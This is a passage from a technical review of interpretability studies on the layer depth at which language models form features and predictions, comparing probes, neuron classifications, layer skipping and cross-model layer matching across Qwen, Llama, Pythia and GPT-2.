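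To compare layers, Wu and Wei trained a linear probe on 100,000 labelled statements at every layer of each model. They measured AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen false statement above a randomly chosen true one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. They define probe error as 1 minus AUROC. The error is between 0.40 and 0.48 at the first layer, which is close to guessing. In models of every size, it falls to a minimum at the layer shown in the table and then rises again.

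The absolute rule doesn't fit, because the best layer moves from 16 to 64. The output-distance rule fits little better, because 8 to 10 layers remain after the best one in the four smallest models, and 16 to 19 remain in the three largest. The fractional rule fits best. A least-squares line through all seven models has a slope of 0.82 and an intercept of −4.6, which lies between the fractional and output-distance rules. Without the 72B model, the slope is 0.71 and the intercept is −0.9, which fits the fractional rule almost exactly.

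So the fit depends heavily on one model. A fit to the other six predicts a best layer of about 56 for the 72B model, eight layers before the one Wu and Wei found. That gap may mean very little because the 72B model's error curve is so flat. Its best layer has only 0.018 less error than its last layer, 16 layers later, whereas the difference in the 0.5B model is 0.084 over just eight layers.

Qwen2.5 provides better evidence because its larger models don't always have more layers. The 1.5B and 7B models have the same number of layers, and their best layers are 18 and 19. The 3B model has more layers than either, and its best layer is 27. In these models, the position of the best layer varies with the number of layers, not the number of parameters.

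Parameter count affects how well the probe works. Wu and Wei compared three pairs of models with equal layer counts, one from Qwen2.5 and two from Qwen3.5, on six tasks each. The larger model had the lower error in all 18 comparisons. These properties are therefore easier to probe in a bigger model, but not necessarily at a different depth. Wu and Wei compared every layer only for truth in Qwen2.5, so the fractional pattern may not hold for their other tasks or families.

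### Test recognition and the first layer

The test-recognition study used a simpler probe, built from 203 pairs of synthetic prompts. Each prompt ends with an answer such as "A" or "B", and in each pair one answer marks the situation as a test and the other as real use. At each layer, the probe is the difference between the two groups' average activations at the answer token. The study then applied this direction to 400 questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half about tests and half about deployment, and scored each question by averaging over all its tokens.

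In Qwen2.5, the depth of the peak doesn't change consistently with model size. The smallest model peaks a third of the way through, the 1.5B and 3B models peak late, and the 14B and 32B models peak very early. The two 28-layer models peak here at layer 27 and about layer 16, a difference that layer count can't explain, although their truth probes peak only one layer apart. In Gemma 2 the peak also comes earlier in the largest model, while both Llama 3.2 models peak near the middle.

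The paper reports each model's peak but not the curve around it, so readers can't tell how flat the curves are. The peak AUROCs are low, between 0.59 and 0.87 across the 11 models. By the usual approximation, an AUROC of 0.75 on 200 questions of each kind has a standard error of about 0.024, so one layer can beat another by 0.02 or 0.03 by chance. The weakest result is for Gemma 2 27B, where the best of 46 layers reaches only 0.586, which is too close to guessing to support a claim that the property has moved.

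The peaks in the large Qwen models are well above chance, but the one in the 14B model almost certainly reflects wording. A relative depth of 0.021 in a 48-layer model is layer 1, and the study reads each layer's activations before its attention runs. At layer 1, therefore, each token's vector is only its embedding, which doesn't depend on context. The score of a question with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ is then

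$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u \cdot E(t_i)$$

where $E(t_i)$ is the embedding of token $t_i$ and $u$ is the probe direction. Each token adds a fixed amount, whatever its neighbours and wherever it stands. Shuffling the words of a question wouldn't change its score. The direction $u$ can't represent the idea of a test either, since it is the difference between average embeddings of answer tokens, which have not yet received any information from the prompts.

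An AUROC of 0.754 at this layer means that the two groups of questions use somewhat different words. None of the 47 later layers did better with this probe. In the 14B model, the probe works best before any token has received information from another. This rules out, for that model, the paper's suggestion that larger models may encode the distinction more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt that is accessible from earlier layers. In the 32B model, the peak is at layer 2, after one round of attention, so context could contribute there.

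The same cue may also explain the small models' scores, even though those scores peak in late layers. Their best scores, about 0.79, are only 0.04 above the first-layer score of the 14B model. If the small models also score around 0.75 at layer 1, their curves could be nearly the same as those of the large models, with a different layer scoring slightly higher than the rest. Publishing the first-layer score for every model would settle this, as would training a simple word-count classifier on the same questions.

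The paper tests for contamination by checking whether the models can complete the questions from memory and whether they assign them unusually high probability. It finds no sign of either. But a model can pick up on wording in questions it has never seen, so these checks don't rule out the simpler explanation.

Wording cues are common in this kind of data. Wu and Wei trained a classifier that uses only words and two-word phrases on 14 public safety datasets, and its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 1.00. They therefore built their own data from closely matched pairs, but some cues remain. For statements about a person's given name, a classifier that sees one statement at a time reaches 0.85 from spelling, because "Gen'ichi" resembles "Genichi Kawakami" more than "Angelo" does.

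The two studies also probe different tokens, which makes an early peak much less likely in Wu and Wei's study than in the test-recognition study. Wu and Wei probe the last token of the prompt, which for Qwen2.5 is a line break that is the same in every example. Before the first layer, this token's vector contains no information about the statement, so the probe could do no better than chance. The model first has to move the relevant information to that token. The test-recognition study averages over all tokens, so the vocabulary of the question is available from the start.

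The contrast in the table is therefore weak evidence that truth and test recognition follow different rules. To compare the properties themselves, researchers would need matched pairs of test and deployment prompts, with the same probe applied to the same token. Until then, the truth result deserves more weight because its data are better controlled, its training set is far larger, and its peaks follow layer count in the two models where layer count does not increase with size.

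### Semantic roles in GPT-2 and Pythia

The best layer for probing semantic roles has an earlier relative depth in the larger GPT-2 model tested, but a later one in larger Pythia models. Griffiths and Musolesi used QA-SRL, a dataset of questions about who did what in a sentence. Given "The dog took a long walk in the park" and "Who took a walk?", the probe has to mark "the dog". The best layer is at 92% of the depth in GPT-2 Small and 71% in GPT-2 Medium. In Pythia, it moves from 17% to 33% and then 42% as the models grow from 70 to 410 million parameters.

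Layer numbers make the two families look much more alike. The best layer moves deeper in both, and the following lines pass through every point:

$$\text{GPT-2: } \ell^* = 5 + 0.5L \qquad\qquad \text{Pythia: } \ell^* = -2 + 0.5L$$

Dividing by $L$ gives relative depths of $0.5 + 5/L$ and $0.5 - 2/L$. As models get deeper, the first falls towards 0.5 and the second rises towards it, so the same slope can produce opposite trends in relative depth. But with only two GPT-2 models and three Pythia models, the matching slopes could easily be a coincidence.

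The layer numbering is also slightly uncertain. Griffiths and Musolesi count the layers of their own models from 0. If they did the same for GPT-2, layer 11 of GPT-2 Small is the last layer rather than the second-to-last, but the slope stays the same.

Layer count explains less when their own models are included. They trained four models from scratch on Wikipedia articles, with 2, 4, 6 and 8 layers, and in each of them roles are easiest to read at the very end of the stack, which in the 6-layer model is the last layer. In Pythia-70M, which also has 6 layers, roles are easiest to read at the first layer. The two models differ in training data, tokenizer and positional encoding, among other things, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

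None of these probes works especially well. On a scale where 100% means marking exactly the right words, they score between 17% and 31% in the models trained from scratch and between 31% and 35% in the two GPT-2 models. In the models trained from scratch, the layer-by-layer probes were trained on only 500 examples, so they may rank the layers differently from better-trained probes.

### Seventeen concepts in Pythia, under four conventions

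In Henry's results, the direction of a trend can depend on how depth is defined. For each concept, he uses 250 pairs of passages on the same topic, one expressing the concept and one meant not to. Most of his curves have several peaks, so he divides them into regions and records the first layer after each region, which he calls the handoff layer. Giving a single depth for each model therefore requires choosing a region.

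| Region used | Pythia-70M | Pythia-12B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallowest | 0.627 | 0.412 | earlier |
| Mean of all regions | 0.730 | 0.681 | earlier |
| Highest-scoring | 0.725 | 0.874 | later |
| Deepest | 0.833 | 0.972 | later |

The last row contains no information about the concepts, because Henry's method forces the deepest region to end at the final layer. With layers counted from 0, the values are 5/6 and 35/36, so a model with random activations would show the same increase. The first version of the paper, from May 2026, reported that depth increased unevenly across the Pythia models. Henry withdrew that claim in August and now says that the direction depends on the convention.

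The shallowest of the four regions is the most informative here because the forced boundary at the end affects it least. Its average handoff layer rises from about 4 in the smallest model to 15 in the largest. A line fitted to all eight models has a slope of 0.36 and an intercept of 2.0, which is between the absolute and fractional rules.

But models of equal depth differ by almost as much as the rules do. The average moves three layers later from the 410M to the 1.4B model, which both have 24 layers, and four layers earlier from the 2.8B to the 6.9B model, which both have 32. If parameter count were the reason, the average should move in the same direction in both pairs, so noise in the method seems at least as likely an explanation.

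Henry tested this by splitting the passages into two halves and choosing the handoff layer separately from each. In seven models from several families, the two halves gave the same layer for only 6 to 14 of the 17 concepts. In Gemma 2 2B, they gave the same layer for 3 of 16. The test counts even a one-layer difference as disagreement, so the errors may often be small.

Different concepts also settle at different depths. Using the highest-scoring region and averaging over 23 models, Henry finds handoff depths from 0.63 for specificity (how detailed a passage is) to 0.91 for the severity of a threat. A model may therefore have no single layer at which "meaning" appears, and two studies that probe different properties could correctly report different depths for the same model.

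### Readable, learned and used

High probe accuracy doesn't show that a model uses a property, and it may not even show that the model learned to represent it.

Griffiths and Musolesi included untrained models to separate what a model learned from what a probe can extract. A transformer with random weights, but with trainable embeddings and a trainable output layer, still scored 24% to 26% on semantic roles. Pretrained transformers with the same trainable parts scored 36% to 45%. When they froze all the embeddings except that of a separator token, the advantage of pretraining shrank to 2.7 and 3.6 percentage points in the two larger models and was no longer statistically significant in the two smaller ones. Much of the original score therefore came from adapting the embeddings to the task.

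Showing that a model uses a property is harder than showing that a probe can read it. In the test-recognition study, the probe does best among the Qwen2.5 models on the 1.5B and 3B versions, with an AUROC of 0.79 on both. But when asked directly whether a prompt comes from a test or from deployment, these models are right 49% and 48% of the time, no better than guessing. The probe does slightly worse on Gemma 2 2B, with an AUROC of 0.76, yet that model answers 77% of the questions correctly. Probe accuracy therefore predicts little about how a model will answer. A model that answers wrongly may still use the information, because it could influence the model's behaviour in ways the model can't report.

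Interventions give more direct evidence. Henry removed each concept's direction from the activations at the handoff layers and measured how well the two groups of passages remained separated at the final layer. The separation fell by 66% on average, compared with 0.07% when he removed random directions. The concept directions therefore affect later layers, at least by this measure. He didn't test whether removing them changed the model's text.

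The choice of layer matters far less. Henry repeated the removal at the same number of other layers at similar depths. The handoff layers had the larger effect in 263 of 493 comparisons (53%), which is indistinguishable from chance. A method can therefore find a direction that later layers depend on without finding a special layer.

Removal can also fail because the probe has found only part of the representation. In GPT-2, removing a concept's direction reduces the AUROC of a newly trained probe from 0.995 to 0.64. In Gemma 2 2B, the AUROC stays at about 0.95. Henry attributes this to Gemma 2 spreading each concept over many more directions, and to 250 pairs being too few to estimate even the main direction reliably.

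The type of probe matters for a similar reason. Across 102 combinations of model and concept, a trained linear classifier reached an average AUROC of 0.998, against 0.965 for the simple difference between group averages. Most of the gap came from the 22 combinations where the simple method scored below 0.95, on which the trained classifier scored 0.12 higher on average. A low score from the simple method, which was used for test recognition, can therefore mean that the method missed information that is present. If it misses more at some layers than others, this will also move the peak.

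### Why a peak is a weak marker of a transition

A probe combines whatever activity in a layer helps to predict one property, so its accuracy doesn't indicate which types of feature the layer contains. For example, a probe for truth might rely on features for particular people and places at one layer and on a general feature for falsehood at another, and be equally accurate at both.

Henry found that a concept's direction changes greatly between the start and the end of a region, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.285 between the two. Two estimates from separate halves of the data at the same layer have a similarity of about 0.97 in most models he checked, so estimation error accounts for little of the change. That baseline comes from the layers where concepts are clearest, and estimates at the start of a region are probably noisier, but the difference between 0.285 and 0.97 is very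 large. Probe accuracy may hardly change as the direction turns, because researchers train a new probe at each layer.

A probe can also work best at a layer far from the features that respond to the property. In the 4-layer model that Griffiths and Musolesi trained, neurons selective for semantic roles such as agent, location and manner are concentrated in the first two layers, but probes read semantic roles most easily after the final layer. The later layers may combine or amplify what the early neurons detected, which would make the roles easier to read without adding a new type of feature.

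The features that matter can also change with model size in ways a probe doesn't detect. Griffiths and Musolesi switched off the neurons most selective for agents in GPT-2 and Pythia, then tested how well a trained probe could still find the agent of a sentence.

| Model | Change in score for agents (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | −9.4 |
| GPT-2 Medium | −0.8 |
| Pythia-70M | −8.3 |
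| Pythia-160M | −1.5 |
| Pythia-410M | +0.5 |

Switching off randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect in any of the models. The small models therefore rely on a few specialised neurons, while the larger ones evidently spread the same information more widely. GPT-2 Medium nevertheless has a better probe score for semantic roles than GPT-2 Small. Comparing only the best layers, layer 11 in GPT-2 Small and layer 17 in GPT-2 Medium, would show a change in depth but miss the change in how the models represent the property.

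## The later transitions: from building features to forming the prediction

A probe can often read a property at many layers, so it doesn't show where a model starts using its features to choose the next token. This later step is easier to look for because its final result has a known form, a score for each token. The unembedding gives the direct effect of any vector in the residual stream on these scores, and researchers have used this to classify neurons. They have also measured how each layer changes the residual stream and what happens when they skip a layer.

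### Neurons that raise or lower a set of tokens

When an MLP neuron fires, it adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, its output weights $w_{\text{out}}$, scaled by how strongly it fires. Multiplying this vector by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ gives a list $z = W_U w_{\text{out}}$ with one number for each token in the vocabulary. The number is the amount by which the neuron directly raises or lowers that token's score. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found three common shapes for this list:

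- A prediction neuron raises a related set of tokens and leaves most others nearly unchanged. One raises the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are usually years.
- A suppression neuron lowers such a set. One lowers tokens that contain an opening bracket.
- A partition neuron splits the vocabulary in two, for example by raising tokens that begin with a space and lowering those that don't.

Two statistics identify these shapes automatically. Skewness measures how lopsided the list is, and kurtosis measures how much of its variation comes from a few extreme values. With $\mu$ and $\sigma$ as the mean and standard deviation of the list, *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) defines them as

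$$\text{skew} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^3\right] \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4\right] - 3$$

Subtracting 3 makes the kurtosis of a normal distribution zero. The table gives the values for three idealised neurons in a model with 50,000 tokens.

| Idealised neuron | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises 300 tokens by 1, no effect on the rest | 0.006 | +12.8 | 162 |
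| Lowers 300 tokens by 1, no effect on the rest | 0.006 | −12.8 | 162 |
| Raises half the tokens by 1, lowers the other half by 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

High kurtosis therefore identifies neurons that act on a small set of tokens, and the sign of the skew distinguishes prediction neurons from suppression neurons. Real neurons also have small effects on the rest of the vocabulary, so their kurtosis and skew are less extreme.

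Gurnee and colleagues applied these statistics to five copies of GPT-2 Medium trained from different random starting weights. Prediction neurons become common after about the halfway point and increase until the end, where suppression neurons suddenly outnumber them. This pattern is almost the same in all five copies, even though only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one copy have a close counterpart in the others. The starting weights therefore have little influence on where these neuron types appear. Comparing the five copies can't show whether the fractional, absolute or output-distance rule is correct, because they all have 24 layers.

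Gurnee and colleagues also found largely the same profile in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-2 uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, but Pythia uses separate ones, so the profile isn't a side effect of sharing a matrix.

Suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token is actually one of those they make less likely. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons fire when such a token is plausible but not certain, and that combining many prediction and suppression neurons with independent errors gives a better estimate than any single neuron. On this view, the model first produces candidate tokens and then adjusts their probabilities.

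Counts of prediction and suppression neurons leave out some neurons that act on the output, because skew and kurtosis can't identify them all. For example, one neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium has unusually large output weights but hardly any direct effect on token scores. When Gurnee and colleagues increased its activation, the final normalisation divided the residual stream by a larger scale. This made the prediction less certain but barely changed the ranking of the correct token.

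### The same profile in models of different depth

Lad and colleagues used the same classification to support the last two of their four stages. The 2025 version of their study covers 16 models with 12 to 48 layers, adding Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 to GPT-2, Pythia and Microsoft's Phi. They report that prediction neurons appear from around the midpoint of a model, peak at about 85% of its depth, and then give way to suppression neurons in the final few layers.

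If prediction neurons start to appear near the midpoint, they start near layer 6 in GPT-2 Small and layer 24 in GPT-2 XL. The absolute rule would put the start in GPT-2 XL at layer 6 and the output-distance rule would put it at layer 42, so both would be far off. The peak is also evidence for the fractional rule, though weaker. A peak at 85% of depth is about two layers from the end in GPT-2 Small and seven from the end in GPT-2 XL, so the output-distance rule would put the larger model's peak at about layer 46 instead of layer 41.

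The start of suppression is harder to match to a rule. "The final few layers" could mean the last two in every model, as the output-distance rule predicts, or the last 15% or so, as the fractional rule predicts. Lad and colleagues plot all their curves against relative depth and describe them in words, without fitting a line to the layer numbers. They also say that the stage boundaries are approximate and that several stages may occur in one layer.

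Their other evidence for a change near the midpoint comes from two curves. A probe for whether two sentences use a word in the same sense works best in the middle layers, and predictions read with the logit lens stay very uncertain until about the midpoint, then steadily narrow. The probe results are weak evidence because accuracy stays between about 0.53 and 0.63 in the five models plotted, and guessing would give 0.5. The logit lens results are more direct evidence, although the method can be inaccurate in early layers.

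To test the last stage, Lad and colleagues ran blocks of five consecutive layers twice. Repeating a block from the second half of a model made the final prediction more certain, as expected if those layers sharpen it. Repeating layers at 80% to 90% of the depth also improved benchmark scores.

The classification has a problem in newer models, including the Llama and Qwen models in this set. Their neurons have an extra set of weights called a gate, and a neuron's contribution to the residual stream is

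$$\text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)\,w_{\text{out}}$$

where $x$ is the normalised residual stream and Swish is a smooth version of ReLU. As Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out, the second factor can be negative. The same neuron can therefore add its output vector in one context and subtract it in another. A neuron that the skew test labels as a prediction neuron may lower its tokens much of the time.

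They also note that reversing the signs of both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. But it reverses the skew, so two neurons that do the same thing can get opposite labels. Since training starts from random weights, equally likely to be positive or negative, both versions should be about equally common. In gated models, kurtosis can still show where neurons begin to act on small sets of tokens, but the sign of the skew can't show where suppression replaces prediction. The evidence that suppression follows prediction therefore comes from GPT-2, Pythia and Phi.

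Looped language models run one block of layers several times before producing an output. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that prediction and suppression neurons in most of these models tend to be in the final group of layers, which runs only once. This suggests that their position depends on where the model produces its output, not on the layer number. In one looped model, Ouro, these neurons are inside the repeated block, and the first layers of each later pass have to undo the conversion to token scores.

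### Where layers switch from erasing to strengthening

Neuron counts depend on the weights alone. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, instead ran models on text and compared each layer's update with the residual stream it was added to:

$$\cos(a_\ell + m_\ell,\; h_{\ell-1}) = \frac{(a_\ell + m_\ell)\cdot h_{\ell-1}}{\lVert a_\ell + m_\ell\rVert\,\lVert h_{\ell-1}\rVert}$$

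Negative values indicate erasing and positive values strengthening, while a value near zero means that the layer writes something new.

In Llama 3.1 70B, the value is close to zero in the first layer, mostly positive in the next few, and mostly negative in the rest of the first half. It turns positive quite sharply near the middle. At about the same place, each layer's update becomes much smaller relative to the residual stream, partly because the stream grows, though the last few layers again make larger changes. Csordás and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B. The three models differ so much in depth, with 32 (8B), 80 (70B) and 126 (405B) layers, that even a rough location near the middle excludes the absolute and output-distance rules for this transition.

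Csordás and colleagues describe two limits of the test. If features are in superposition, strengthening one may also change others. The measure can also miss new features when a layer adds them while changing existing content. Suppose the stream is $(10, 0)$ and a layer adds $(-2, 20)$. The cosine between them is about −0.1, which suggests slight erasure, although nearly all of the update is a new feature. The change of sign therefore shows a change in how layers affect existing content, but not which types of feature they add.

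Gerstner and Schütze appear to find the opposite pattern. They compared the direction each neuron reads with the direction it writes in 12 gated models, including Llama 3.1 8B. Neurons in the early and middle layers tend to strengthen the direction they detect, while those in later layers tend more towards removing it. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the earlier neurons build features and the later ones sharpen the prediction.

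Both results can be correct because they measure different things. The weight comparison counts every neuron equally, however rarely it fires, and leaves out attention. The residual cosine measures everything a layer adds on real text, so neurons that fire frequently count for more. In GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, Gurnee and colleagues found that almost all neurons that fire very frequently write nearly the opposite of what they read, and that most of these neurons are in the first quarter of the network. A few of them could make an early layer erase on balance even if its typical neuron strengthens. Nobody has tested this explanation in a gated model such as Llama. Still, the conflict between the two measures shows that "erasing" and "strengthening" layers are poor labels for feature types.

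### What happens when a layer is skipped

An intervention can show whether later computation depends on a layer. Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time by passing the residual stream on unchanged, then measured how much this changed the updates of all later layers. They used 10 examples from GSM8K and took the largest change over all tokens and examples.

In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the first half of the model changes what many later layers do. Skipping one in the second half affects later layers much less, but it changes the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping an early layer does.

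The difference is larger for future tokens. In a second version of the test, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only up to a certain position in the text and measured the effect on later positions. Skipping layers in the second half of the network had hardly any effect, except for a few near the top. They conclude that the first half gathers information and builds results that later tokens can use, while the second half mainly refines the prediction for the current token. Under the logit lens, intermediate predictions start to approach the final one at about the layer where the effect on future tokens fades.

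Part of this difference comes from layer position alone. A change to an earlier token can reach a later one only through attention in a higher layer, and a layer near the output has few layers above it. This effect should produce a gradual decline, so it doesn't explain a sharp drop near the middle.

The boundary is less clear in Qwen3. The 8B and 14B models show a weaker version of the Llama pattern, but the 32B model is an exception. Its early layers seem to work independently of one another, and it starts to combine information from earlier tokens only around layer 40, mostly in a single layer. A transition can therefore depend on one unusual layer that developed in training, and no rule based on layer count would predict where that layer is.

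Csordás and colleagues see the second half as an inefficient use of depth. Their comparison of two Qwen2.5 models, in which layers at the same relative depth match best, also suggests that a deeper model spreads similar work over more layers. But layers that make small, similar updates aren't necessarily unused. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, measured how quickly representations diverge as the distance between layers grows, and summarised this as one number per model. Even if every layer wrote something unrelated to the others, this number would stay below 2, because each layer adds to a stream that keeps its earlier content. In 15 of 16 models it was lower still, which they attribute largely to correlated updates rather than idle layers.

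### Two transitions in Qwen2.5

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* gives the clearest numbers for the later transitions. In its Qwen2.5 results, the sign change roughly fits the fractional rule and both logit-lens measures fit the output-distance rule, as the number of layers remaining after each transition shows. The table uses the HellaSwag results of the instruction-tuned models for the sign change and the top-five overlap.

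| Model | $L$ | Sign change: relative depth | Layers left | Overlap: relative depth | Layers left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 0.61 | 11 | 0.86 | 4 |
| 7B | 28 | 0.64 | 10 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 14B | 48 | 0.58 | 20 | 0.96 | 2 |
| 32B | 64 | 0.69 | 20 | 0.97 | 2 |

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* reports the relative depths and concludes that they stay stable as models grow. The number of layers left after the sign change, calculated here from the paper's table, roughly doubles from the 28-layer models to the deeper ones, so the fractional rule fits best. With one constant fitted for each rule, the typical (root-mean-square) error is 2.1 layers for the fractional rule and 4.8 for the output-distance rule.

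For the overlap measure, the number of layers left doesn't grow in deeper models. The output-distance rule has a typical error of 1.1 layers, compared with 1.4 for the fractional rule. That difference is too small to decide between the rules, and most of the error comes from the 1.5B model. The paper also notes a mild rise in relative depth with model size for its logit-lens measures. The output-distance rule predicts such a rise, because two layers are a smaller share of a deeper model.

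The full results allow a stronger comparison because they cover three versions of each size on three test sets, giving nine measurements per size. The next table shows the average number of layers remaining after the transition, excluding one logit-lens value that placed the transition at layer 2. The output-distance rule predicts that every model has the same average as the 28-layer model, while the fractional rule predicts that the average increases in proportion to the number of layers.

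| Measure | 28 layers: found | 48 layers: found | 48 layers: fractional | 64 layers: found | 64 layers: fractional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign change | 10.4 | 17.9 | 17.8 | 18.9 | 23.7 |
| Half of maximum KL | 4.0 | 6.4 | 6.9 | 5.0 | 9.1 |
| Overlap above 0.3 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 5.1 | 3.2 | 6.9 |

The overlap crossing now clearly fits the output-distance rule better than the fractional rule. In all 36 measurements it occurs with one to five layers remaining, and in the 64-layer models it misses the fractional prediction by nearly four layers. The sign change matches the fractional rule almost exactly at 48 layers. At 64 layers it comes later than that rule predicts, but is still closer to it than to the output-distance rule. The half-maximum measure follows the fractional rule at 48 layers and the output-distance rule at 64.

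This suggests that the later layers contain at least two transitions. The switch to strengthening comes at roughly the same relative depth, while the final tokens become readable only a few layers before the output. Lombardo and colleagues also found a late boundary that stays close to a fixed distance from the output in Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2. The evidence is narrow because the nine measurements per size come from closely related models. A lower overlap threshold would also move the crossing to an earlier layer, and its distance from the output might then grow with model depth.

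### Training versions and test sets

Each size has three versions: a base model, an instruction-tuned model and a model that DeepSeek trained on long reasoning texts. On HellaSwag, the sign change differs by at most one layer between versions of the same size, and the overlap crossing by at most two. The paper concludes that training on long reasoning doesn't make models use more of their depth for each token. If anything, the sign change on GSM8K comes two to four layers earlier in the reasoning models than in the instruction-tuned ones.

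Harder problems don't push the transition deeper either. In all four instruction-tuned models, the sign change comes earlier on competition maths (AIME 2024) than on school maths. But its depth still depends on the test set. In the 14B model, it comes five layers later on GSM8K than on HellaSwag, at a relative depth of 0.69 rather than 0.58. That difference is as large as the whole range across model sizes on HellaSwag.

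The authors admit that the logit-lens measures are unstable, and the sign change in the similarity curve is too. In the 7B base model, a version trained on mathematics, the change comes at layer 12 on GSM8K and at layer 17 on the other two test sets. The curve starts out positive, turns negative and becomes positive again, so small fluctuations around zero can produce an extra crossing.

The depth at which a prediction forms also varies between tokens. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) finds that the top predictions in early layers tend to be frequent tokens, which later layers replace with words that fit the context. Predictions of function words such as "the" settle in earlier layers than predictions of content words or recalled facts. An average overlap curve therefore depends on the mix of words in the test set, and a text with more function words could move the crossing to an earlier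 layer in the same model.

Much longer tasks may change the pattern further. In *Do Agents Think Deeper?*, Cui and Luo (2026) studied models working as agents over several turns of research, coding and table analysis. In Qwen3 and MiniMax-M2, the sign change comes at relative depths of about 0.26 to 0.47, well before the 0.58 to 0.75 found in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models. The output doesn't settle until about 0.89 to 1.00. In later turns, the cosine switches between positive and negative more often in the middle and deep layers of Qwen3, so a single crossing describes the change less well.

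Cui and Luo also report that skipping a middle or late layer has a larger effect in later turns, and conclude that agents use more of their depth as a task becomes more complex. However, the text grows with every turn, and they measure the effect on later layers by the largest change at any position. A longer text has more positions, so the largest change can be greater even if the model works in the same way. Comparing turns with equally long texts would separate the effect of complexity from that of length.

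## Matching the layers of a shallow model to those of a deeper one

Researchers can compare two models directly by finding which layer of the deeper model most resembles each layer of the shallower one. Unlike neuron counts, probes and the logit lens, this doesn't require them to decide in advance what to look for. If layers at the same relative depth match best throughout the models, the features in them probably also change at the same relative depth, whatever those features are.

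### Linear maps from Qwen2.5 1.5B to 14B

Csordás and colleagues used this approach to find out whether a deeper model does anything new with its extra layers. They took two Qwen2.5 models, the 1.5B version with 28 layers and the 14B version with 48, and trained a separate linear map from every layer of the first to every layer of the second. This took 1,344 maps and 80 GPU-days. The map $f_{\ell m}$ takes a token's vector at layer $m$ of the small model and tries to reproduce the same token's vector at layer $\ell$ of the large one. Its relative error is

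$$\frac{\lVert h_\ell^{14B} - f_{\ell m}(h_m^{1.5B}) \rVert_2}{\lVert h_\ell^{14B} \rVert_2}$$

An error of 0 means the map reproduces the large model's vector exactly. A map that always returned zero would have an error of 1.

The method works only if both models split text into the same tokens. For reliable results, the models should also have been trained independently, because a small model trained to imitate a large one might resemble it for that reason alone.

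Csordás and colleagues used the small model's activations to predict those of the 14B model and found that layers at the same relative position predict each other best, so the errors form a diagonal pattern. They reasoned that if the 14B model did new kinds of computation, the small model's activations would predict the results poorly, and only about 28 of the 14B model's 48 layers would be predictable. They conclude that the large model is more likely a "stretched out" version of the small one, which does the same computation in smaller steps.

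### What each rule would look like on the same plot

If the small model's layers are plotted on the horizontal axis and the large model's on the vertical axis, the best matches under the fractional rule lie on a line from corner to corner that rises 1.7 layers for each layer of the small model. Under the absolute rule, the line rises one layer at a time and stops at the large model's layer 28, so its top 20 layers have no match. The output-distance rule gives a parallel line that starts at layer 21, so the bottom 20 layers have no match.

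The last column of the table shows the case in which the large model's extra layers are all in the middle, and the four layers at each end correspond one to one with those of the small model.

| Layer of the 1.5B model | Fractional | Absolute | Output-distance | Extra layers in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 4 | 24 | 4 |
| 9 | 15 | 9 | 29 | 14 |
| 14 | 24 | 14 | 34 | 24 |
| 19 | 33 | 19 | 39 | 34 |
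| 24 | 41 | 24 | 44 | 44 |

A corner-to-corner diagonal rules out the absolute and output-distance rules for the stack as a whole, since both differ from the fractional prediction by ten layers in the middle. But it hardly distinguishes the fractional rule from the case with extra layers in the middle, because those two never differ by more than three layers and agree at the centre. Csordás and colleagues show the errors as a heat map and describe the diagonal without fitting a line to it, and a bend of three layers is easy to miss by eye.

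The bend is even harder to see because neighbouring layers resemble each other. In Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine similarity between the residual stream at one layer and the next is often close to 1. Gahtan and colleagues use a reference case in which the layers' updates are equally large and unrelated. In that case, the similarity between layer $\ell$ and a later layer $m$ is $\ell/m$ on their scale from 0 to 1, which gives 0.57 for layers 4 and 7 but 0.93 for layers 41 and 44. Layers in most real models are even more alike. A map that predicts layer 41 well should therefore predict layer 44 almost as well, so the plot is least informative near the output.

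A diagonal also doesn't prove that the two models take the same steps. Both start from the current token and end with a prediction of the next one. If each model gradually replaced information about the current token with information about the next, layers with a similar mixture of the two would match best, even if the models did quite different things in between.

Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one pair and call for tests on deeper models. Comparing two models with the same number of layers, such as Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, would also help. Every rule predicts the same diagonal for that pair, so the diagonal's width would show how precisely the method can locate a match.

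### Nearest neighbours in 24 models

In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) ran a much wider test on 24 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model the same 2,048 web texts and recorded the activations at the last token. At a given layer, each text's nearest neighbours are the ten other texts with the most similar activations. Two layers count as similar if the texts have many of the same neighbours in both. This measure needs no shared tokenizer or trained map.

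One of their examples is a text about training for ice climbing. Seven of its ten neighbours are the same in layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and many of the neighbours end by inviting the reader to follow someone on Twitter. In layer 30 of Llama, all ten neighbours are different from those in layer 10, and six of them are also neighbours in layer 40 of Gemma.

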